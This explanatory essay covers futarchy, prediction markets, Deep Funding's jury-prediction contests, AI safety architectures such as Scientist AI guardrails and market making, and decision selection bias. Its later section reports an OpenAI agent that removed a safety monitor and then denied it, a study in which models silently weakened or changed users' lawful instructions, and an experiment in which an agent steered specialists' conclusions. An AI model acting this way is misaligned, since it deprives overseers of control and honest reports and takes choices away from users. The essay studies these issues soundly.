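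The jury data support some of Buterin's assumptions better than others. kronosapiens found 89 per cent agreement on comparisons between very different projects but only 63 per cent between similar ones, not far above the 50 per cent that coin tosses would give. The low agreement on similar projects may do little harm to the grants, since two similar projects will often deserve similar amounts. Jurors who took longer didn't make better decisions, which is a bigger problem for the idea of well-considered bits. This may be because hard comparisons take longer, but the finding gives no reason to think that more deliberation would have improved the data.

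A later version replaced the contest with trading. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a market in which bots, models and human traders bet on how valuable a jury would judge each repository to be. The resulting values determine the grants. Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, approved $350,000 to be divided this way in one round. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, traders gain if they move the price towards the evaluators' answers and lose if they move it away from them. This is close to Hanson's market mechanism, except that it uses a human verdict instead of measured welfare.

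The contestants' reports show that a forecaster can be a simple formula. One entry, described in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, blended eight public signals, including past funding data and figures from the code-hosting site GitHub, and was tuned to 162 known jury comparisons. Its error was 0.910, 12.2 per cent lower than the simplest version's 1.037. But the error was measured on the same comparisons used for tuning, so the gain on new ones could be smaller. Tuning such a formula identifies which public statistics tend to match jurors' judgements, which doesn't require a deep understanding of software.

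That contest also added up absolute errors instead of squared ones, which changes what a contestant should submit. Suppose three jurors say that B deserves 2, 2 and 16 times as much as A. Squared errors in the logarithms of these ratios favour the geometric mean, 4. Absolute errors favour the median, 2, which gives one eccentric juror less influence. With so few jurors, the choice of formula affects how much each juror's judgement counts.

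Human answers are the scarce resource. Another contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* complained that the signal from jurors was even sparser and weaker than before. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of the jurors' voting tool, describes incentive problems and an AI-based model made to help jurors vote. Such help could save time and let a jury cover more projects. But if jurors mostly accept the suggestions, the contest rewards AIs for predicting another AI, and the jurors' own judgments no longer have much influence on the results.

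### Other designs that separate prediction from choice

Researchers worried about powerful AI have proposed similar divisions of labour for other reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, argues that AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, are dangerous because they will tend to preserve themselves and compete with people. Training an AI to imitate humans may not help, since humans are agents too.

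Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part develops theories that explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Both parts are Bayesian, meaning they assign probabilities to many possible explanations instead of settling on one. This is meant to prevent overconfidence when several theories fit the data but predict different outcomes.

The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail around a more agentic system. Before the agent takes an action a, the guardrail estimates the probability of a harm H that people have defined, and it lets the action through only if

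P(H|a) < τ,

where τ is the highest risk they will accept. Futarchy compares a policy with the status quo, whereas this rule compares an action with a fixed limit. Suppose a new treatment has a 2 per cent chance of serious harm and the existing one has a 5 per cent chance. A guardrail with a 1 per cent limit blocks the new treatment, even though patients would be safer with it. Futarchy would approve it if the welfare measure counted that harm and little else changed. The fixed limit makes more sense for actions that could cause a catastrophe, where doing nothing is usually safe.

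In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple asks for more than a probability from a trained model. In his proposal, people and AI systems together write a formal model of the world and a formal statement of what they want from it. An AI then searches for a plan, which people examine before anyone carries it out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed a similar approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), where a verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets a safety specification within the world model. Even with a valid proof, the result can be bad if the model leaves out something important.

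Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes something closer to how a well-run organisation works. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them and estimate their consequences, and people choose among them. Other systems then carry out limited tasks under supervision. No automatic rule turns an estimate into a decision, so people keep more discretion than voters would under Hanson's futarchy. But they also have to understand the options well enough to choose, which futarchy tries to spare voters.

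Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses a forecaster and an adversary. Given a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge design is safe, the forecaster estimates the probability that a particular human will say yes after hearing all the arguments. The adversary then presents whatever information or argument will move that estimate furthest. If pointing out a weak joint lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.3, the adversary can then gain by showing that a second support carries the load, which raises it again. The exchange continues until nothing moves the estimate. The human then answers, and the forecaster is rewarded for putting a high probability on that answer. A well-trained forecaster should anticipate the whole exchange and start close to the final estimate.

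Like distilled human judgement, market making predicts a human verdict, so it inherits human mistakes. Hubinger responds that the adversary can profit again by exposing a misleading argument. This works only if people can recognise the correction. If a false argument is persuasive and the reply is too technical to follow, the forecaster does best by predicting the wrong answer.

| Design | Who sets the objective | Who predicts | What the prediction is scored or checked against | What happens to the prediction |
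|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futarchy with AI traders | Voters, who define a metric | Competing AIs and people | The metric's later value | Prices select the policy |
| Distilled human judgement | A jury, through sample answers | Competing AIs and people | The jury's answers | The best-fitting mixture becomes the answer |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | People, who define harm and a limit | One non-agentic AI | Data about the world | It blocks actions that are too risky |
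| Dalrymple's architecture | People, in a formal specification | A formal world model | Human review and, in the later version, proof | It clears or stops a plan |
| Drexler's open agency | People, who choose among plans | Several specialised AIs | Criticism from other AIs | It informs a human choice |
| Market making | A person, who asks a question | One AI, facing an adversary | The person's final answer | It becomes the answer |

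Only Buterin's essay builds directly on futarchy. It describes Hanson's conditional markets and offers distilled human judgement as a related mechanism. The others resemble futarchy because they also separate prediction from choice. Hubinger started from AI safety via debate, an earlier proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

The designs had also reached very different stages by late 2026. Decision markets already controlled treasuries, and Deep Funding had paid out grants or approved money for them. The Scientist AI was a research plan backed by LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government agency, had set aside £59 million for Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI. Drexler's model is a way of arranging AI systems more than a single product, and teams of AI agents that wait for human approval already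 share some of its features. Hubinger published his idea without an experiment. The most widely used designs handle grants and treasuries, where a mistake costs money, and their use provides little evidence yet about the dangerous systems that worry Bengio.

### Moving AI to the values side

Up to this point, AI has made the predictions and humans have set the objectives. In February 2026 Buterin proposed using AI for the objectives as well. In an earlier post, dated 2 February and reproduced in part by Crypto News Navigator, he described a division much like Hanson's. He wrote that most blockchain governance would come to combine something like a prediction market with a separate system for setting preferences. Anyone could trade in the market, and good decisions would earn money.

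The preference system would work on opposite principles. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin calls time on ‘vibes’ governance for Ethereum*, votes couldn't depend on how many tokens someone owned, because a rich buyer could acquire 51 per cent of them. Voting would also be anonymous, ideally with software that prevents people from proving how they voted, which makes votes hard to buy. Hanson relies on ordinary elections to express preferences, but organisations on a blockchain often have no reliable list of members, so they have to design their own voting systems.

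Members of a DAO face thousands of decisions and have no time to study most of them, so they delegate their votes and then lose influence over what the delegate does. On 21 February Buterin proposed giving each person an AI agent that would learn from their writing, conversations and stated preferences, and vote on their behalf. When the agent was unsure how the person would vote on something important, it would ask them and supply the relevant background. Other tools would collect and summarise many people's views before anyone voted, since averaging uninformed opinions doesn't produce an informed one. For confidential matters such as pay disputes, a personal agent could examine the records inside a sealed computing environment and report only its judgement.

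Under Buterin's proposal, the person keeps authority and the agent handles routine votes, which he distinguishes from rule by AI. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes his warning that a system in which "AI becomes the government" would produce "slop when AI is weak" and be "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong".

A personal agent is a form of distilled human judgement in which the owner is the only juror. It extrapolates from the few questions its owner has answered to the many that the owner hasn't. It therefore needs regular checks against the owner's considered views, preferably on questions chosen at random, because an agent that asks only when it is unsure will miss the cases in which it is confident but wrong. Errors shared by many agents would matter more than individual ones. If most voters' agents run on the same model, and that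 model leans slightly towards one side whenever an owner's views are unclear, the lean could decide a close vote.

Some critics would keep AI out of voting altogether. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post promoting a rival voting system called BeTrueCore, accepts Buterin's diagnosis of low turnout and concentrated power but argues that people should cast their own votes, with cryptography keeping them secret. Secrecy would help voters who fear pressure, but it wouldn't give anyone time to study thousands of proposals.

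Buterin's betting proposal falls somewhere between the two sides. According to CoinDesk (2026), he suggested that AI agents could bet on whether governance proposals would be accepted, which would help filter out spam. These agents would earn money by predicting what voters will approve, even if it would make the voters worse off, whereas futarchy pays traders to predict a proposal's results.

Under Hanson's division, citizens never vote on individual policies, which also eases the shortage of attention that personal agents are meant to solve. An AI assistant could still help by showing a voter which past decisions a proposed definition of welfare would have reversed.

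## The case against dividing values from beliefs

Futarchy and the AI designs that resemble it separate what people want from how to get it. Hanson told Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for judging values with a system for gathering information, and that he would replace only the information system. Some critics think values and beliefs can't be separated. If they are right, more accurate forecasts won't fix the problem.

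In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) says he doesn't "think values and beliefs can be so easily separated", and he would bet against futarchy succeeding even if somebody adopted it. Yet he reckons that among three hundred people picked at random, he would probably be the closest to Hanson's views.

Cowen doesn't argue the point at length, but other remarks on his list suggest his reasons. He doubts that facts can be cleanly separated from the theories and frameworks people use to describe them. He also values democracy less for finding the best policies than for letting people express themselves and maintaining morale and cohesion. Hanson agreed that government does more than choose policies, and replied that he had never said separating values from beliefs was easy. So they disagree about how much goes wrong when people try it anyway.

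### Beliefs inside the measure

A voter may want air quality in the welfare measure only because she wants fewer children to get asthma and believes that dirty air causes it. Suppose she thinks a ten-point improvement in air quality prevents 300 cases a year, when the true figure is 100. She will give air quality three times the weight it deserves by her own standards. Traders can't correct her mistake, because they bet on the measure as written.

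If a voter values clean air because it reduces asthma, Hanson's defenders can tell her to put asthma in the measure and let traders estimate how air quality affects it. This works when officials can count what people ultimately want. Nobody can count how friendly a city is, so voters have to pick a substitute and guess how closely it tracks friendliness.

Voters can also guess which policies a weight will select. A motorist who expects a heavy weight on air quality to bring in a congestion charge may vote for a light one, however much he likes clean air. He is then voting on the charge, using his own forecast. Hanson considers an extreme version, in which representatives who want a certain road add such a large bonus to the welfare measure for building it that traders would have to approve it. He would let courts strike down such definitions, and he argues that if this failed, futarchy would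 at worst turn back into something like ordinary democracy. That limits the damage, but judges would still have to decide what counts as a value and what counts as a policy.

Other values concern how people reach a decision. Residents may accept a plan that their neighbours voted for but resent the same plan if a formula selects it. Hanson allows the measure to count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a city could add points for every household its planners consult. A preference for deciding by vote is harder to include, because if markets make every decision, no ordinary policy can earn points for having come from a vote. Those points would matter only for a proposal to hand some class of decisions back to voters, which futarchy allows markets to approve.

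Hanson expects voters who are asked only about values to express their values more and their beliefs less. He may be right, but the morale Cowen has in mind probably depends on people feeling that they decide things, and voting on how much weight air quality should get may not make them feel that way.

### A city rejects its own formula

Cowen's objection is most serious if people discover what they value only when they see the options. Suppose a city votes for a measure made from three scores between 0 and 100, for commuting time (C), air quality (A) and rent (R). Higher scores are better, so a high R means cheap housing. The voters choose these weights:

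W = 0.5C + 0.2A + 0.3R.

Traders then forecast the results of two proposals. One adds bus lanes. The other, the Riverside plan, demolishes 2,000 old homes by the river to make room for a road and apartment towers.

| Option | Commuting | Air | Rent | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bus lanes | 58 | 58 | 50 | 55.6 |
| Riverside plan | 70 | 45 | 60 | 62 |

The Riverside plan wins easily. Then residents see the drawings, and most of them want it stopped.

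Residents who reject the new road may not believe the forecast. If they expect the road to fill up with traffic, they disagree with the traders about a fact, and Hanson designed futarchy to overrule the public in such disagreements. Their rejection counts against dividing values from beliefs only if they accept the forecast and still say no.

Perhaps the residents chose the wrong weights. With 0.3 on commuting, 0.5 on air and 0.2 on rent, the bus lanes beat the Riverside plan 56.4 to 55.5. But residents who really care that much about air should also prefer cleaner air to shorter commutes in other decisions. If they don't, changing the weights will only produce results they dislike in those decisions.

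The city could check whether the measure is missing a term by asking residents about a plan that has the same three scores but uses a disused rail yard. Any formula that uses only C, A and R rates the two plans equally, whatever its weights. So if residents welcome the rail yard plan and reject the Riverside plan, the measure is missing something. Subtracting one point for every hundred homes demolished would lower the Riverside plan's score from 62 to 42, below the score for no change.

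Now suppose that a year earlier the same residents had sincerely told a pollster they would happily give up the riverside district for faster commutes. They came to care about the district only when someone proposed to knock it down. More careful drafting would not have helped, because the value did not yet exist. Without the earlier poll, this case would be hard to tell apart from a missing term, since people who now love the district may remember always loving it.

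Only a new value fully supports Cowen's argument. Even then, the city can amend the measure, so it loses only time and whatever it demolishes in the meantime. Hanson's design offers some protection, because a second market can veto a proposal that looks harmful under next year's definition of welfare. A trader who foresees the outcry can bet that the council will add a penalty for demolition within the year. If enough traders agree, the plan fails. But these traders are then betting on what the city will come to value, as well as on its commutes and rents.

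### Learning the measure from examples

Hanson replies that representatives can refine the measure by comparing how each version handles test choices. A footnote in his paper describes a different method, suggested by Peter McCluskey. Representatives would select a range of hypothetical choices between outcomes, and private groups, rather than the representatives, would propose formulas. A jury or the legislature would later decide a random sample of the choices. The official measure at any time would be the formula that traders expect to make the fewest errors on that sample.

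In the city example, a test might be to choose the better of two imaginary cities. Suppose a jury will decide 200 of these. The three-score formula would differ from the jury on 44 (22 per cent), and a formula with a penalty for demolition would differ on 28 (14 per cent). If traders foresee this, the formula with the penalty becomes official before the jury meets. Buterin's distilled human judgement also has people predict a jury's answers, but here those answers only determine what counts as a better outcome, and traders still have to forecast what each policy would do.

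McCluskey's method suits people who are better at judging examples than at choosing weights. It would probably catch the missing demolition term if the test cases described demolished homes. Otherwise, a formula would not be penalized for ignoring them. The method would help less with values that people form only when their own street is at risk, because jurors compare imaginary cities they don't live in.

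Hanson also doubts that reactions to particular cases deserve so much trust. He compares a measure of welfare to a curve fitted to scattered points. Each point is someone's judgement of a case and contains some error. The larger the errors, the simpler the curve should be, because a curve that passes through every point reproduces the errors. The outcry over the riverside might be one of those errors, in which case it was correct to leave it out of the formula.

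Human judgements of this kind vary a lot, as they did among the Deep Funding jurors. But jurors who disagree may want different things, in which case averaging their answers produces a compromise and doesn't correct an error. One person's value judgement can be an error only when compared with a more stable standard, such as what she would say after more thought. If she is still forming her values as she sees the options, that standard may not exist yet.

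### Minorities and the rich

The city in the example had one clear majority against the plan. When groups want different things, the majority can write the measure, and markets will then pursue it in every policy. Hanson notes that giving groups different weights in his square-root measure could produce affirmative action or discrimination. The effect is larger than the weights suggest. Suppose two groups share a total output of 200, of which the majority receives x. If the majority's weight is w and the minority's is 1, the measure is

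w√x + √(200 − x).

If policy can move output between the two groups without loss, the weighted objective is highest when x ÷ (200 − x) = w², where x is the majority's output and w is its weight relative to the minority's. With equal weights, each group gets 100. If the majority doubles its own weight, it gets 160 and the minority gets 40.

The bill of rights and the penalties for violations in Hanson's design protect people better from specific abuses than from steady neglect. Ordinary legislatures also neglect minorities, but a small group that cares intensely about one bill can trade its votes on other bills to block it. Under futarchy, the group could still bargain over the terms of the welfare measure, but only before it knew which policies those terms would select.

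Critics usually object that the rich can place larger bets. Hanson replies that betting differs from voting because a rich trader who pushes a price the wrong way loses money to people who know better. The rules could also limit how much each person bets. He adds that rich and selfish traders might approve policies that hurt the rich, since each has much more influence over whether their own bet pays than over the law. This argument is less convincing for someone with a huge stake in a single decision, such as the developer of the riverside towers.

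Betting also doesn't stop the rich from influencing the measure itself. If landlords persuade representatives to lower the weight on rent, they affect every later housing decision, and no trader can profit by correcting the weight. In his manifesto, Hanson calls futarchy ideologically neutral because it could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want. Since the measure can change policy that much, anyone who can afford to lobby has a strong incentive to influence the vote on it.

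### Betting on later approval

The law professor Michael Abramowicz proposes a system without a fixed measure, called predictocracy, in which markets forecast whether later decision-makers will approve of a decision. Hanson, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, quotes the main idea from Abramowicz's 2008 book, which is that the market would decide which bills became law. Legislators would still vote on actual bills, but their votes would only determine which traders were rewarded or punished for their predictions.

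For the Riverside plan, the city might create an asset that pays $1 if, five years from now, a randomly chosen council member judges that the plan was right. If the price settles at $0.35, the city doesn't build. This way, nobody has to assign a numerical value to a demolished home. The method also works for decisions too small to have a visible effect on national welfare.

Abramowicz illustrates the dispute with two markets, one predicting that a policy will raise measured welfare and the other that people will later call it a bad idea. He would guess that the measure had left something out. Hanson would guess that people had failed to notice a real benefit, because voters who misunderstand a policy beforehand will misunderstand it nearly as badly afterwards. Hanson therefore expects futarchy to add a few errors about values and remove an enormous number about consequences. He gives no figures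 for either, so the argument depends on which kind of policy one has in mind. Tariffs favour Hanson's view because shoppers may never connect them with higher prices, while Abramowicz's view is stronger when the effect is something people can hardly miss, such as an empty riverside.

Another weakness of predictocracy is that a policy can change who judges it. Five years after the demolition, the old residents have moved away and the families in the towers like living there. A council member who depends on those families' votes will approve of the plan. Traders can foresee this, so the price is high and the city demolishes the district against the wishes of almost everyone who lives in it. A measure with a demolition penalty would still count the lost homes.

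*Book review* (2008), on McCluskey's blog, describes *Predictocracy* as full of good ideas but less convincing than it could have been. Abramowicz, who wrote the book, still prefers traditional representative government because the alternatives are so uncertain. Hanson comes close to predictocracy in *Governance By Jury*, an Overcoming Bias post about letting random juries approve policy changes. The danger is that someone will keep proposing the same change until a jury approves it by mistake. If juries wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad proposals and a company would gain $10 million from one, each attempt is worth $500,000 to it on average. Hanson suggests that after a jury approves a proposal, people could bet on whether another random jury would do the same.

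### Leaving the gaps to a model's judgement

AI developers face Cowen's problem whenever instructions don't cover a situation. They could follow futarchy and fix an objective in advance. OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026 puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions are incomplete, while remaining under human oversight.

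That judgement has limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects purely literal obedience, because it fails in cases the user didn't foresee, and also rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made.

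Abramowicz would act on a reliable forecast of later approval, but OpenAI wants its models to use such a forecast only to help people think again. If the city asked an AI forecaster about the Riverside plan, it would get 62 for the plan and 50 for no change, with no mention of the homes. A model that behaved as OpenAI intends should tell the planners that 2,000 households would have to move and ask whether they meant to leave that out. Residents might then discover what they think of the plan before the city commits to it.

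The city would give up an easy way to check the AI's work. It can measure commuting times in five years and score a forecaster against them, but it can't measure whether a model was right to mention the lost homes and not the lost view of the river. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

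Models don't always disclose when they replace a user's instructions with their own judgement. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 42.8 per cent of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7 per cent. The average for the other 13 models was 5.8 per cent, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol reached 12.4 per cent. Users couldn't decide whether to accept changes they didn't know about, though some might have preferred the altered drafts. The wide range suggests that silent overrides depend heavily on how developers train a model, and that models can use judgement without them.

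Telling people about a judgement may not be enough to leave the choice with them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to extend or end a policy. On each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, selected by coin flip. The specialists chose the option it favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. More than half the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

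The trial is a problem for both approaches. OpenAI relies on users to decide for themselves after a model raises a concern, but these experts mostly adopted the agent's view. Futarchy needs the factual analysis to leave the choice to people, and here the choice of method largely settled the recommendation. Scoring forecasts against results would discourage some bad methods, but only forecasts about the chosen option could be scored. The people who set the objectives would also need protection, since an AI assistant that helped them choose weights could sway them in the same way.

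If the objective is fixed, people cannot respond to something nobody thought of when writing it. Optimisation can also enlarge any error in the measure. The hospital board considering an AI scan reader could reduce both risks by asking people, or a separate model, to look for effects that its measure omits, and by keeping the right to refuse an option that scores well. Each refusal would bring back some of the less informed judgement that futarchy is meant to replace. To limit this, the board could write down the missing term that justified the refusal and apply it to later decisions. If Cowen is right, the board will sometimes have good reason to refuse an option but be unable to write down the term that justifies the refusal.

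## Whether a conditional estimate shows the effect of a decision

A board can agree on the right measure and still choose badly if the estimates it compares don't show the effect of its decision. In futarchy, bets on a policy pay according to welfare in the cases where the policy passes. Welfare in those cases depends partly on the policy's effects and partly on whatever else tends to be true when such a policy passes.

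Statisticians write P(A|B) for the probability of A given that B happens, and P(A|do(B)) for the probability of A if somebody makes B happen whatever the circumstances. Rain is likely on days when most people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

The hospital board that is considering an AI scan reader could easily confuse the two. Suppose the hospital scores 0.70 on its measure in years when it has plenty of money and 0.50 in lean years, and each kind of year is equally likely. The board buys the reader in 80 per cent of good years and 20 per cent of lean ones. The reader itself lowers the score by 0.02. The expected score given a purchase is then

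0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.64,

and without a purchase it is 0.54. If the board ignored its finances when deciding, the figures would be 0.58 with the reader and 0.60 without it.

A forecaster who can't see the accounts should report 0.64 and 0.54, since those are the best predictions of what the auditors will find. Those estimates make the reader look 0.10 better than the old system when it is 0.02 worse. Hanson calls this decision selection bias, which arises when the fact that someone made a decision is evidence about the outcome beyond the decision's own effect.

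### How the objection grew

Hanson knew of the problem from the start, and he put it first among the potential difficulties in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002. His main example is a market on whether moving US troops would lead to war. A president may move troops because of secret intelligence that war is coming. War would then be more likely after a troop movement even if the troops helped to deter it.

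*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) showed that the bias doesn't require secrets. It imagines US voters in October 2016 who want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush makes a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and everyone knows the list. The states differ in whether Kim Jong-un, North Korea's leader, keeps power.

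| Kim's fate | States where Clinton wins | States where Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| He stays in power | 2, with an attack in 1 | 2, with an attack in 1 |
| Rebels overthrow him | 1, with no attack | 2, with no attack |

The winner does not affect whether an attack happens in any of the seven equally likely states, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 whoever the voters choose. But an attack happens in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins. The market's estimates of the chance of an attack would therefore be 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, and voters who followed them would elect Bush even though this would not make an attack less likely.

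A reader objected that if people learn Kim's fate before the election, they can take it into account, and the chance of an attack is then the same for both candidates. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade before the news arrives and the decision is made after it. Traders could also bet separately on each combination of candidate and fate, and combine the prices. For Clinton this gives 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7, which is correct. But ten such yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and almost all of them would end up void. Anders_H preferred a binding promise that the market alone would choose the president.

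Philosophers distinguish between evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken, and causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Whichever theory is right, the hospital board wants to know how the reader affects patients.

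The blogger Dynomight added in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, that letting the market decide can itself create a bias. The example is a blog whose owner reads a banned commenter's appeal only if traders put the chance of reinstatement above 25 per cent. Suppose the price is 30 per cent and a trader thinks the true chance is 20. If she is right, the price will probably fall below 25 and her bet will be void. If she is wrong, the price will probably stay up and she will lose. So she and other sceptics don't bet, and the price is too high.

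### Two coins

Dynomight later gave a simpler example, which Hanson quotes and analyses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organisers toss whichever coin has the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other.

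Given what is known at the outset, A is the better coin. But suppose traders expect to learn before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will jump to nearly $1, the organisers will toss it and the contracts will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyers will get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth almost $1 even to someone who thinks B has only a 59 per cent chance of heads.

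Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, even though everyone knew A was more likely to land heads. Twenty-four hours before the close, Bailey revealed what kind of coin B was, and the prices became correct.

The experiment confirms that conditional prices can be badly wrong as forecasts of a decision's effect, but it doesn't show futarchy making a bad decision. The rule tosses B if B always lands heads and A otherwise, so the chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836, much better than the 0.60 from always tossing A.

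Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which the bias lasts until the close. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 they close the markets at once, on a 2 they reveal the nature of coin B, and on anything else they do nothing. The close is as likely to come before the revelation as after it. Let U be the fair price of B before anyone knows the truth, assuming that B stays ahead of A. Half the time the organisers toss B uninformed, and a contract pays 59 cents on average. The other half, traders learn the truth first, and the contract pays $1 with probability 0.59 and returns the buyer's U otherwise:

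U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U).

This gives U ≈ 0.74. With B at 74 cents and A at 60, the organisers toss the worse coin whenever the market closes first. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but with B at that price they would also choose it over a coin that landed heads 70 per cent of the time.

### Why different payouts don't help

Critics also have a theorem about bets that organisers refund. Suppose the organisers toss a single coin only if the final price Y reaches a threshold c. Let Z be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A trader pays x and later receives f(x, Y, Z), where f can be any function that returns x when Y is below c.

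Two traders might both think there is an even chance that the price will reach c, and agree on everything that would follow if it did, including a 70 per cent chance of heads. They disagree only about the chance of heads if it doesn't, which one puts at 50 per cent and the other at 10. Their overall estimates for heads are 60 and 40 per cent. But both get their money back if the price stays below c, so under any formula f the bet has the same expected value for both, and they will pay the same price for it. No formula can therefore make the price reveal their overall estimates.

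The proof is sound, but its result is narrower than it may seem. It covers a single market, while futarchy has a second one that prices the alternative. It concerns whether prices reveal beliefs, but a government may only need the better option to have the higher price. It also assumes the organisers never toss the coin when the price is low. If they sometimes do, the two traders' bets are no longer worth the same.

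Dynomight's 2022 post uses this opening to fix the market in appeals. If the price ends above 25 per cent, the owner reads the appeal and the bets stand. If it ends below, the owner rolls a ten-sided die and reads the appeal only on a 10, in which case every bet becomes ten times as large. Each bet is a tenth as likely to count but has ten times the stake, so its expected value is the same, and traders can bet on what they believe wherever they expect the price to end.

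### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. He attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set the price but before someone makes the decision. A government can avoid this sequence by basing the decision directly on market prices, or by letting people who know what the decision-maker is thinking trade. It can also announce the time of the decision just beforehand, so traders needn't fear that the decision will depend on something they don't yet know. Writing on Overcoming Bias, he adds that the government should measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before it, so that any news comes out early.

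For the hospital, this would mean letting the finance director trade. In a good year, the prices would then settle at 0.68 with the reader and 0.70 without it, and the board would correctly reject the reader.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance when the decision will come, as in the second coin market. Hanson would then hold a new market just before each possible moment and add waiting as a third option. Bets on B would count only if the organisers tossed it that day, before anyone could learn more, so B would trade at 59 cents, below A. Waiting might be better than tossing either coin immediately, since a well-informed choice between them gives an 83.6 per cent chance of heads. This works for the coins, but for a government each extra round of markets divides the available traders and money further.

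In an earlier reply, Hanson argued that prices move towards whichever version of the conditional probability wins bets, and that decision-makers should want the same version. The hospital is a counterexample if the board decides on its own. The estimate of 0.64 wins bets because it correctly predicts what happens in years when the board buys, but the board would harm patients by acting on it. Hanson's answer is convincing only when the price already reflects whatever drives the decision, which his remedies are meant to ensure.

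Hanson also thinks the bias is rare. Suppose traders believe a company's shares would be worth $60 without its chief executive and either $90 or $20 with him, with equal chances. The board knows which, so it keeps him only when the shares would be worth $90. Shares therefore trade at $90 in the "keep" market and $60 in the "dump" market, although on the traders' own information dismissing him is better, because the shares would be worth only $55 on average with him. Hanson gives a similar example on Overcoming Bias, using an oval of possible values, and says he designed it to be as bad as possible. When he varies the correlation between the two values, the prices usually favor the better choice. This is somewhat reassuring, but how often bad cases occur among his ovals is weak evidence of how often they occur in real decisions, where boards often act on facts that outsiders lack.

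Other defenders of futarchy argue that the distortion fades for bids that would trigger the decision. Suppose a trader thinks a coin has a 40 per cent chance of heads, and the organisers will toss it only if its price passes 50 cents. She can safely pay 45 cents, because she will get a refund unless other people push the price past 50, presumably after learning something good about the coin. But a trader who lifts the price from 49 to 51 cents herself can't treat the new price as evidence, so she should bid that high only if she believes the coin is worth it. On this argument, prices are too high for options that are unlikely to win and roughly right for the winning option.

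The argument works if the decision immediately follows the last bid, but it fails in the second coin market. A trader whose 65-cent bid for B puts it ahead of A loses six cents on average if the market closes before the revelation. If the revelation comes first, she has a 59 per cent chance of gaining 35 cents and otherwise gets a refund. Over both cases, she expects to make about seven cents. This defence therefore depends on Hanson's condition that no information arrives between the price and the decision.

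### When the market is in charge

Critics have a further objection that applies even when market prices determine the decision. Suppose a city is considering an expensive monument that would lower welfare by 0.02. Welfare without it will be 0.80 in good times and 0.40 in bad times, and the two are equally likely. If traders believe that monuments pass in 70 per cent of good times and 30 per cent of bad ones, they should estimate welfare at 0.66 with the monument and 0.52 without it. The monument would pass, despite lowering welfare, because traders take approval as a sign of good times. A bailout could be rejected because they would take its approval as a sign of crisis.

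This reasoning is weaker close to the decision. By then the two prices determine whether the monument passes, so its passing gives traders no information beyond the prices. The estimate for the monument should move to its true value of 0.58, but the estimate for rejection may stay at 0.52 when it should be 0.60. If everyone expects approval, bets on rejection will almost certainly be void, so nobody can make money by correcting the estimate or lose money by leaving it wrong. The city then builds the monument because of that error.

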